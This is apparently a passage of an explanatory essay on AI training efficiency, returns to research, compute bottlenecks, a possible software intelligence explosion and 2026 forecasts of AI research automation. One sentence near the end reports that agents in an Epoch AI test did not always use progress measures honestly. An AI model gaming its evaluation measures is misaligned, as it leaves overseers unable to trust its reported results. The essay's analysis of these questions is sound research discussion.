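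Gundlach and colleagues found this pattern when they trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. At a loss of 3.4 above the minimum, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. At 2.5, which takes more compute to reach, it needed 29 times as much. By contrast, a modern transformer and one without its main post-2017 improvements had almost parallel curves, so those improvements saved about the same fraction of compute at every size tested.

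The team then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023:

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| LSTMs to early transformers | 352 times |
| Kaplan's rule for model size to Chinchilla's | 3.7 times |
| All changes that don't depend on scale | 2.6 times |
| Total | about 3,360 times |

The change of rule matters more at large scale because Kaplan and colleagues had recommended too little text for large models. On a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold gain counts equally, the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total gain. For models trained with only 10¹⁶ operations, efficiency may have improved about 20-fold over the decade, less than the gain from better hardware. Laboratories with large budgets therefore benefited far more from the same published ideas.

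Measured efficiency can also improve at a steady rate without a steady supply of new ideas. Suppose developers train the same kind of sparse transformer with more compute each year. Its efficiency advantage over LSTMs would grow by about 63% a year, but its advantage over ordinary transformers would stay at about two times, so the rate of progress measured against them would be zero.

### Objections and a 2026 follow-up

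The LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ operations, so the main result extrapolates across about five orders of magnitude. Over that range, a small error in slope can change the result greatly. An earlier version of the paper gave a total gain of 6,930 times, about twice the current figure. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) quotes the earlier number. Gundlach and colleagues report that the two large changes still account for most of the gain if the difference in slopes is 25% larger or smaller.

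The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, while few have done the same for LSTMs. Better settings might narrow the gap. Scale also can't explain all the improvement in models. Anson Ho points out that they improved over the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data is a more likely cause.

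*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach's 2026 follow-up, uses records from the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest in training speed. The compute needed fell by a factor of about 1.6 a year between 2019 and 2026, nearly matching the 1.58 that the earlier paper implies for models of similar scale. But the two sources disagree about 2019 to 2023, when the experiments imply a total gain of 2.85 times and the speedrun data imply 6.77 times.

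The speedrun gains were about the same for models with 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, and slightly larger for the small ones. This supports the finding that the gains from most changes don't depend on scale. It is weak evidence about changes as large as the move to transformers, since the contest hasn't produced one. If efficiency improves 1.6 times a year, a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's compute would need almost five years to match a given model of the leader's.

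### Better algorithms, better data and distillation

Estimates of algorithmic progress usually combine three kinds of gain. A better algorithm learns more from the same text with the same compute. Better data lets the same algorithm train on more useful text. Distillation transfers abilities from another model that has already been trained.

Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han separated the effects of training data and training recipes in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, September 2026). They chose a publicly available recipe and text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on different combinations. At 10¹⁹ operations, the newest data reached the same test scores as the oldest with 12 times less compute, and the newest recipe did so with 3.7 times less. Using both reduced the compute needed about 15-fold, well below the 44-fold reduction expected from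 multiplying the two gains.

That is good news for a small laboratory, because the text collections are public and the experiments used small models. But Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering helps large models less, because large models have the capacity to learn from lower-quality text too. Most of the collections are also selected from the same web crawl, which limits how much better they can get. Better recipes also keep very large training runs from breaking down, an important benefit that the study leaves out.

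Some gains that seem to come from better data come from using text more efficiently. Andrej Karpathy matched the largest GPT-2 model on one test with under 30 billion tokens, while the original training probably processed about 100 billion. Part of the saving came from making fewer passes over the text and choosing a better ratio of text to model size. Gundlach estimates that better text alone, at the same dataset size, accounts for only a two- to fourfold gain over this period.

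Distillation can look like an even larger gain if the compute used to train the teacher is left out. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance and took 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. That is a 33-fold improvement for the student alone, but training both models took 103% of the teacher's compute.

Standard estimates of training compute include only the compute used to train the student, so they can count the teacher's contribution as algorithmic progress. Hooker cites small models that have overtaken larger ones as evidence against scaling, but some of them may owe part of their success to such teachers. Estimates based on prices can have the same problem. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to run a model of given ability falls about threefold a year, after allowing for cheaper hardware and competition, but part of that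 fall may come from small models that learned from increasingly capable teachers.

Distillation also gets harder as the student shrinks. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The teacher scored 71.5% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, while a student with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1% and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. On the competition problems in MATH, even the smallest student scored 83.9%, against the teacher's 97.3%, so a narrow test can make the savings from distillation look much larger than they are.

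The essay concludes that distillation can probably reduce the compute needed for a broad range of abilities severalfold, but not tenfold. That may be the largest saving available to a laboratory on a modest budget. It still depends on someone else's large training run, and the owner of the teacher model can restrict access.

### Can small experiments find the best ideas?

Small experiments are a good guide when an improvement saves the same fraction of compute at every size. The main changes to transformers since 2017 seem to do this, as do most of the speedrun gains. Karpathy's agent also found changes on a 12-layer model that worked on a 24-layer one. A laboratory with a few processors can find such improvements, but Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that together they reduce the compute needed by less than a factor of ten.

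Other results change with model size. Keller Jordan, who founded the speedrun, has warned that some of its tricks probably won't work on larger models. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that looked good on small models and failed on large ones. Conversely, reinforcement learning for reasoning would probably have done little for a model as small as GPT-2, because a model must sometimes succeed before it can learn from its successes.

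Even scaling rules have had this problem. Kaplan and colleagues recommended too little training text partly because they worked with small models, where details such as the parameters that represent tokens distort the trend. Their rule was nearly right at the sizes they tested but became increasingly inefficient for larger models.

One remedy is to test an idea at several sizes and compare the slopes. In the invented example above, runs at 10¹⁸, 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations would together take about 1% as much compute as a run at 10²². But if the new method's exponent were measured as 0.095 instead of 0.10, the predicted saving at 10²² would fall from 100-fold to 32-fold, and at 0.105 it would rise to 316-fold. The test could identify a promising method, but researchers would still need a larger run to confirm how much it saves.

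Developers use most of their research compute before the final run. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated the split for three companies, using stock-market filings for two of them, the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. Two research projects have published their own accounts of their compute use, *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) for the Olmo 3 language models and *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) for the speech model Moshi.

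| Developer or project | What the share measures | Final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | R&D compute spending | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | R&D compute spending | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | R&D compute spending | 12.3% |
| Olmo 3 | GPU hours for development and final runs | 18% |
| Moshi | Total project compute | Under 4% |

Besides experiments, the rest can include generating synthetic data and training models that the company never releases. Chips also often sit idle between experiments, so spending overstates the number of operations used in research. Still, the pattern is similar for companies with very different budgets. OpenAI's R&D compute cost about $5 billion in 2024, more than 20 times as much as Z.ai's ($216 million) or MiniMax's ($141 million) over roughly comparable 12-month periods.

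Even companies that follow the leaders evidently have to do a lot of their own testing, although they can learn from the leaders' publications and copy what works. MiniMax's higher share fits the idea that followers need fewer experiments, but without its video models the share would be about 12%, close to Z.ai's. Because of this testing, a laboratory that budgets only for the final run will greatly underestimate the compute it needs.

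Sakana AI argues that scarce compute can encourage bolder ideas. DeepSeek introduced GRPO, a training method that other laboratories adopted, when it had far less compute than OpenAI. But Anson Ho notes that modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models came from Google and OpenAI, which could try their ideas at large scale. Ho doubts that a laboratory with a tenth of the leaders' compute can make up the difference through better research.

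A modest budget is most useful for problems that can be fully tested at small scale. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, expect AI to help more with problems like making models run faster, where checking a result takes little compute, than with designing new architectures. But such improvements often have a low upper limit. For example, if software already uses half of a chip's capacity, even a perfect version can only run twice as fast.

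## How much would efficiency gains speed up AI progress?

Suppose researchers found a way to train models to the same performance with a tenth of the compute. The time this saves depends on how fast training efficiency was already improving. If efficiency improves tenfold each year, as Anson Ho estimates, the breakthrough saves one year of ordinary progress. It saves 2.1 years (log 10 / log 3) if efficiency triples each year, and almost five years at the NanoGPT speedrun's 1.6-fold yearly gain.

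A breakthrough in efficiency makes later models arrive sooner, but efficiency keeps improving at the same rate as before unless the breakthrough also makes further improvements easier to find. It could do this by letting a laboratory run more experiments or more AI researchers on the same chips, for example.

### Why a faster pace is hard to keep

AI assistants that make researchers more productive speed up progress, at least for a while. Cotra estimates that for AI to double Anthropic's overall progress, improvements in methods and data would have to come two to three times as fast. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, and compute follows its previous trend, the pace of these improvements grows with the square root of labour, so labour would have to become 4 to 9 times as productive.

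Keeping up the new pace takes an even larger boost, because a laboratory that moves faster uses up the easy ideas faster, and each further improvement then takes more work. Cotra roughly guesses that, after several months of faster progress, the necessary boost is now about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a boost of about twelvefold, though such self-reports are unreliable.

A constant tenfold boost would put research at most about three years ahead, and the pace would gradually fall back to normal. OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3-fold a year, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, and at that rate hiring alone would multiply labour by ten in under three years. For progress to keep accelerating, each improvement in AI has to make AI even better at research.

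### A model of the feedback loop

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, model this loop for a time when AI can do all AI research. They ask whether software progress would accelerate even if the amount of hardware stayed fixed, and they call such acceleration a software intelligence explosion.

Their simplest example has one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, AI software is twice as efficient, so the same hardware can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. Each doubling in efficiency takes longer than the last, even though the number of researchers keeps doubling.

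If the second doubling takes only three papers and the third takes four and a half, the doublings last 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, each a quarter shorter than the one before. If that pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months.

The general model uses one number, the returns to research, or r. It gives how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. To double efficiency once, cumulative effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last. Twice as many researchers share that work, and the time per doubling changes by a factor of

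2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

The table assumes that the first doubling takes one month:

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Length of the fifth doubling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 100 days | 5 doublings in the first 10 months |
| 1 | 1 | 30 days | 12 doublings in a year |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 19 days | No finite answer after 9.2 months |
| 3 | 0.63 | 5 days | No finite answer after 2.7 months |

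The growth in the last two rows can't continue indefinitely, because there is a limit to what a fixed set of chips can do, and r must eventually fall to zero. Eth and Davidson see no reason why that limit should lie just above human level. They cite a rough estimate that a brain performs about 10²⁴ operations between birth and age 30, while developers were training models with close to 10²⁶ in early 2025. If both numbers are about right, training could become much more efficient. The model also doesn't account for duplicated work. Ten researchers rarely achieve in a month what one would achieve in ten months, and allowing for this would bring all the rows closer to steady growth.

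Progress can be fast even while it is slowing down. With r at 0.7, software would become about 30 times better in the first year, which Eth and Davidson consider roughly similar to today's yearly progress from software and hardware together. The starting speed therefore matters as well as r. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, which simulates the same loop, treats the initial speed-up from automation as a separate parameter.

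### Is r above 1?

Researchers estimate r by comparing the growth of efficiency with the growth of research effort over the same years. Eth and Davidson collected estimates by Epoch AI for several fields, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* quotes a later one for language models:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
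| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (samples needed) | 1.6 |
| Language models | 1.9 |
| Boolean satisfiability, a class of logic problems | 3.5 |

Most of these estimates are above 1, but they are very uncertain. The 90% range for image recognition is 0.8 to 2.4, and even that is reliable only if the number of people publishing papers is a good measure of research effort. Most of the estimates for AI also concern the compute needed to train a system, whereas the feedback loop depends on the compute needed to run one, because that determines how many AI researchers the hardware can run. Only the estimate for reinforcement learning measures sample efficiency, and it is of little use for working out how many AI researchers a laboratory could run.

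Eth and Davidson estimate that r is about 1 to 4. They reach the upper part of that range by allowing for better scaffolds and later training, and for new abilities that efficiency figures don't capture. They think each of these could raise r by up to a factor of two, so the upper end depends heavily on judgement.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI gets a lower figure. Tadepalli pools four estimates of efficiency growth, focusing mainly on the compute needed to run a model. The pooled estimate is 0.92 a year in natural logarithms, or about 2.5-fold annual growth. Research staff grew by 0.86 a year on the same scale, so r is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

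Changing only the efficiency rate shows how sensitive the answer is:

| Yearly efficiency gain | r | Length of each doubling relative to the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times (NanoGPT speedrun) | 0.55 | 1.8 |
| 2.5 times (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| 10 times (Ho) | 2.7 | 0.65 |

The speedrun rate and Ho's estimate are for training, so they are imperfect substitutes for what the model requires. But both are serious estimates of algorithmic progress, and they lead to opposite conclusions.

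Tadepalli also argues that AI has to learn more research tasks as well as become more efficient. If AI can do only some of the tasks, making it more efficient at those helps less and less, because people still have to do the rest. But learning more tasks without becoming more efficient spreads a fixed amount of compute over more work. Tadepalli therefore calculates a second return, for how quickly AI takes over the remaining human tasks, and requires both returns to exceed 1. The estimate for the second return, based on the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, is 3.45.

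When Tadepalli varied all the inputs within plausible ranges, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. The more useful finding is that efficiency was the lower of the two returns in 80% of simulations. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fastest fifth.

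In this model, better sample efficiency in training could speed up progress indirectly, by helping AI learn research tasks with few examples and so reducing the share of tasks that only people can do. A method that needs a tenth of the text but produces an AI model of the same size doesn't let a laboratory run more AI researchers.

### The compute bottleneck

All the historical estimates of r come from periods when researchers' compute was also growing, so some of the improvement credited to research effort may have come from running more experiments. If AI multiplies the number of researchers while the hardware stays fixed, the researchers may have to wait for experiments to finish.

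Economists often describe such cases with a CES production function, short for constant elasticity of substitution. If researchers and compute have equal shares and both start at 1, research output is

(½ × researchers^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity σ measures how easily one input can replace the other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will use about σ% more compute per researcher. When σ is below 1, output has a ceiling of 2^(σ/(1 − σ)), however many researchers there are. With compute fixed, the formula gives:

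| σ | Output with 10 times the researchers | With 1,000 times | With unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | No limit |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.08 |

At 0.8, the bottleneck leaves room for a large increase in research output. At 0.1, a million extra AI researchers would achieve almost nothing.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies used far more of it per researcher. This gives an elasticity of 2.58, so compute and labour would be good substitutes.

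Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption, measuring compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it could support. These experiments are near the size of the best models, so they take more compute as those models grow. The price of one experiment rose faster than wages, yet the companies still spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. That suggests that researchers can't do without large experiments. The estimate of σ was −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

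The two estimates lead to opposite forecasts. If σ is above 1, the loop can accelerate when r is above 1. If σ is below 1, it can accelerate only if new ideas make later ones so much easier to find that progress would explode even with a constant number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They took the split between research and training compute from one press report about OpenAI in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This does no harm if the ratio really was constant, but it means that the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run never changes in the data, which is a serious problem for estimating how much that number matters. They acknowledge that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" for this reason.

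The case in between, where σ is exactly 1, is also unfavourable to an explosion. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* assumes that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research output. The feedback loop increases only labour, so effective returns are a third of the measured r. Progress accelerates only if effective returns exceed 1, so r would have to exceed 3. Among the estimates listed earlier, only the one for Boolean satisfiability is that high. If labour and compute had equal shares, r would have to exceed 2.

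Eth and Davidson reply to the bottleneck objection in several ways. More efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If someone could train a model like GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments at that scale. AI researchers could also find bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the answer is clear and analyse the results more thoroughly. And they could concentrate on work that needs little training, such as building better scaffolds.

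The first reply works only if small experiments remain informative. Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms don't increase the number of near-frontier experiments, because a lab uses the same algorithms to train a better frontier model, which still takes all the compute. Eth and Davidson partly agree, writing that if the best model were a GPT-12, researchers might learn little from experiments the size of GPT-3.

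Their best evidence that small experiments can be enough is that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. But predicting how a known method will scale is easier than finding out whether a new one works, and many ideas that looked good on small models have failed on large ones.

Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent progress at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year. But Anthropic's compute is growing, so we can't infer from its experience what would happen if compute were fixed.

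### How needing fewer samples could help

An experiment that trains a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D operations. If a new method reaches the same result with a tenth of the tokens, in a single pass and with a model of the same size, the compute for one experiment is enough for ten. Each experiment also finishes sooner, which matters because Eth and Davidson consider training time a second possible bottleneck. AI researchers, however many there are, may have to wait months for each new generation of models.

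Most known ways to train a model on less text, such as larger models, repeated passes over the same text and ensembles, use extra compute. They help when text is scarce, but they worsen any shortage of compute, so a laboratory that relied on them would run fewer experiments.

Reducing the number of experiments per discovery is more promising. ShinkaEvolve searched for a better balancing loss with 30 small training runs, while a less selective search might use thousands. Running fewer experiments helps even when each one has to be large.

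In the CES model, learning more from each experiment is equivalent to having more compute. With σ at 0.5, unlimited researchers can at most double research output. If each discovery took a tenth as many experiments, that ceiling would rise from 2 times to 20 times the original output, but output would still be limited. Whitfill and Wu likewise argue that a fixed gain from learning from smaller experiments, even a thousandfold one, doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. The loop would keep accelerating only if AI researchers kept finding ways to learn more from the same amount of compute.

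### Who gains from greater efficiency?

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguish two effects of efficiency gains. More people can afford a given level of performance (the access effect), and everyone gets a better model for the same investment (the performance effect). They adapted the distinction from earlier work on methods that need less data, so it applies to sample efficiency too.

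Suppose that training a model with some new ability takes 10²⁷ operations today. A large laboratory can use 10²⁶ operations and a small one 10²⁵. If efficiency improves tenfold each year, the large laboratory can train the model after one year and the small one after two. By then, the large laboratory can train a model that would take 10²⁸ operations with today's methods, so the small laboratory is still behind by a factor of ten.

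Sakana AI hopes that techniques developed on modest hardware will spread to countries without large clusters. The access effect supports this, since a hospital or a government department may need only a model that is good enough for a particular job. In a race for the best model, the performance effect matters more. A small laboratory that kept a tenfold improvement secret could match a competitor with ten times its compute. Once the laboratory published the method, the competitor could use it too and would regain its lead.

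The lead could even grow if the new method saves more compute in large training runs than in small ones, as the switch to transformers did.

The same example applies to dangerous abilities. The developers with the most compute will usually discover them first, and others will follow as efficiency improves. Governments therefore have some time to prepare between the first appearance of an ability and its wide availability. Faster efficiency growth shortens that time, in the example from about two years if efficiency triples each year to one year if it grows tenfold.

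### Rules based on training compute

Efficiency gains also weaken laws that identify powerful models by their training compute. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. If efficiency triples each year, a developer could match a model just above that threshold about two years later with a tenth of the compute, which would be far below the threshold. The law would still cover the largest new models, but it would miss a growing number that are as capable as those it originally covered.

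A government could lower the threshold each year as efficiency improves, but it would need to know the rate, and current estimates range from less than twofold to tenfold or more a year. Some improvements, such as better scaffolds, also leave training compute unchanged.

Eth and Davidson expect compute-based rules to become outdated especially quickly in a software intelligence explosion, because the leading developers would make large advances on hardware they already had. They still consider such rules a valuable start, but would add continuous monitoring of companies' research progress and tests of the most powerful systems the companies use internally.

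### The forecasts of November 2026

METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before led several forecasters to expect advanced AI sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August, even the most aggressive of them had given only a 50% chance of this before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

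Their date for the superhuman researcher doesn't depend entirely on a feedback loop. One of their methods extends the recent rate of improvement with no further acceleration and still gives July or September 2027, depending on how they treat uncertainty about its inputs. Another extends the productivity gains that staff report and gives mid-2028. Full automation of white-collar work so soon afterwards, however, requires very fast progress once AI has taken over the research.

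The team's own model had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November at less than 4%. That could mean the model's forecast was too low, or that METR's estimate, which outsiders can't fully check, is too high. Several of the team's methods start from that estimate, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it seems.

Dwarkesh Patel, who in June had stressed how inefficiently models learn, has also moved his forecast much earlier. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. His main argument is an analogy with mathematics, where AI has solved famous problems without showing much ability to ask deep new questions. That is a limitation in mathematics, because the field exists to extend human understanding. But AI laboratories mostly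 want to know what makes training work better, so persistent testing of many well-defined ideas would be enormously valuable to them.

Cindy Wu objected that defining a good measure of progress is most of the work. Patel (2026) replies in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that AI research already has such measures, including the loss on unseen text and the speed at which a system masters an unfamiliar video game. Data has driven much of the progress, but Patel argues that the data improved mainly through better filtering and synthetic text, which machine-learning researchers can produce without expertise in other fields.

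This only partly answers the objection. Obtaining an exact measure can still require a large training run, and Epoch AI's test showed that agents don't always use measures honestly. Both problems are smaller for mathematical proofs.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more cautious. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a discussion with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project published on November 27, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

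Erdil traces the disagreement mainly to one assumption, the "software-only singularity", the idea that AI could keep making its own research more productive, over many orders of magnitude, with fixed compute and a roughly fixed amount of outside data. For this to happen, r in the models above would have to stay above 1 for a long time, and AI researchers would have to find ways around the shortage of experiments. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to justify much confidence in such a singularity and gives it a 10–20% chance over the next three years.

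They also differ on what happens to sample efficiency. Kokotajlo expects the data inefficiency of current systems to "melt away relatively quickly" once AI has automated AI research and progress accelerates. This requires AI systems that still learn inefficiently to be good enough at research to find the solution. If they are not, people would have to do more of the work of improving sample efficiency before progress could accelerate.
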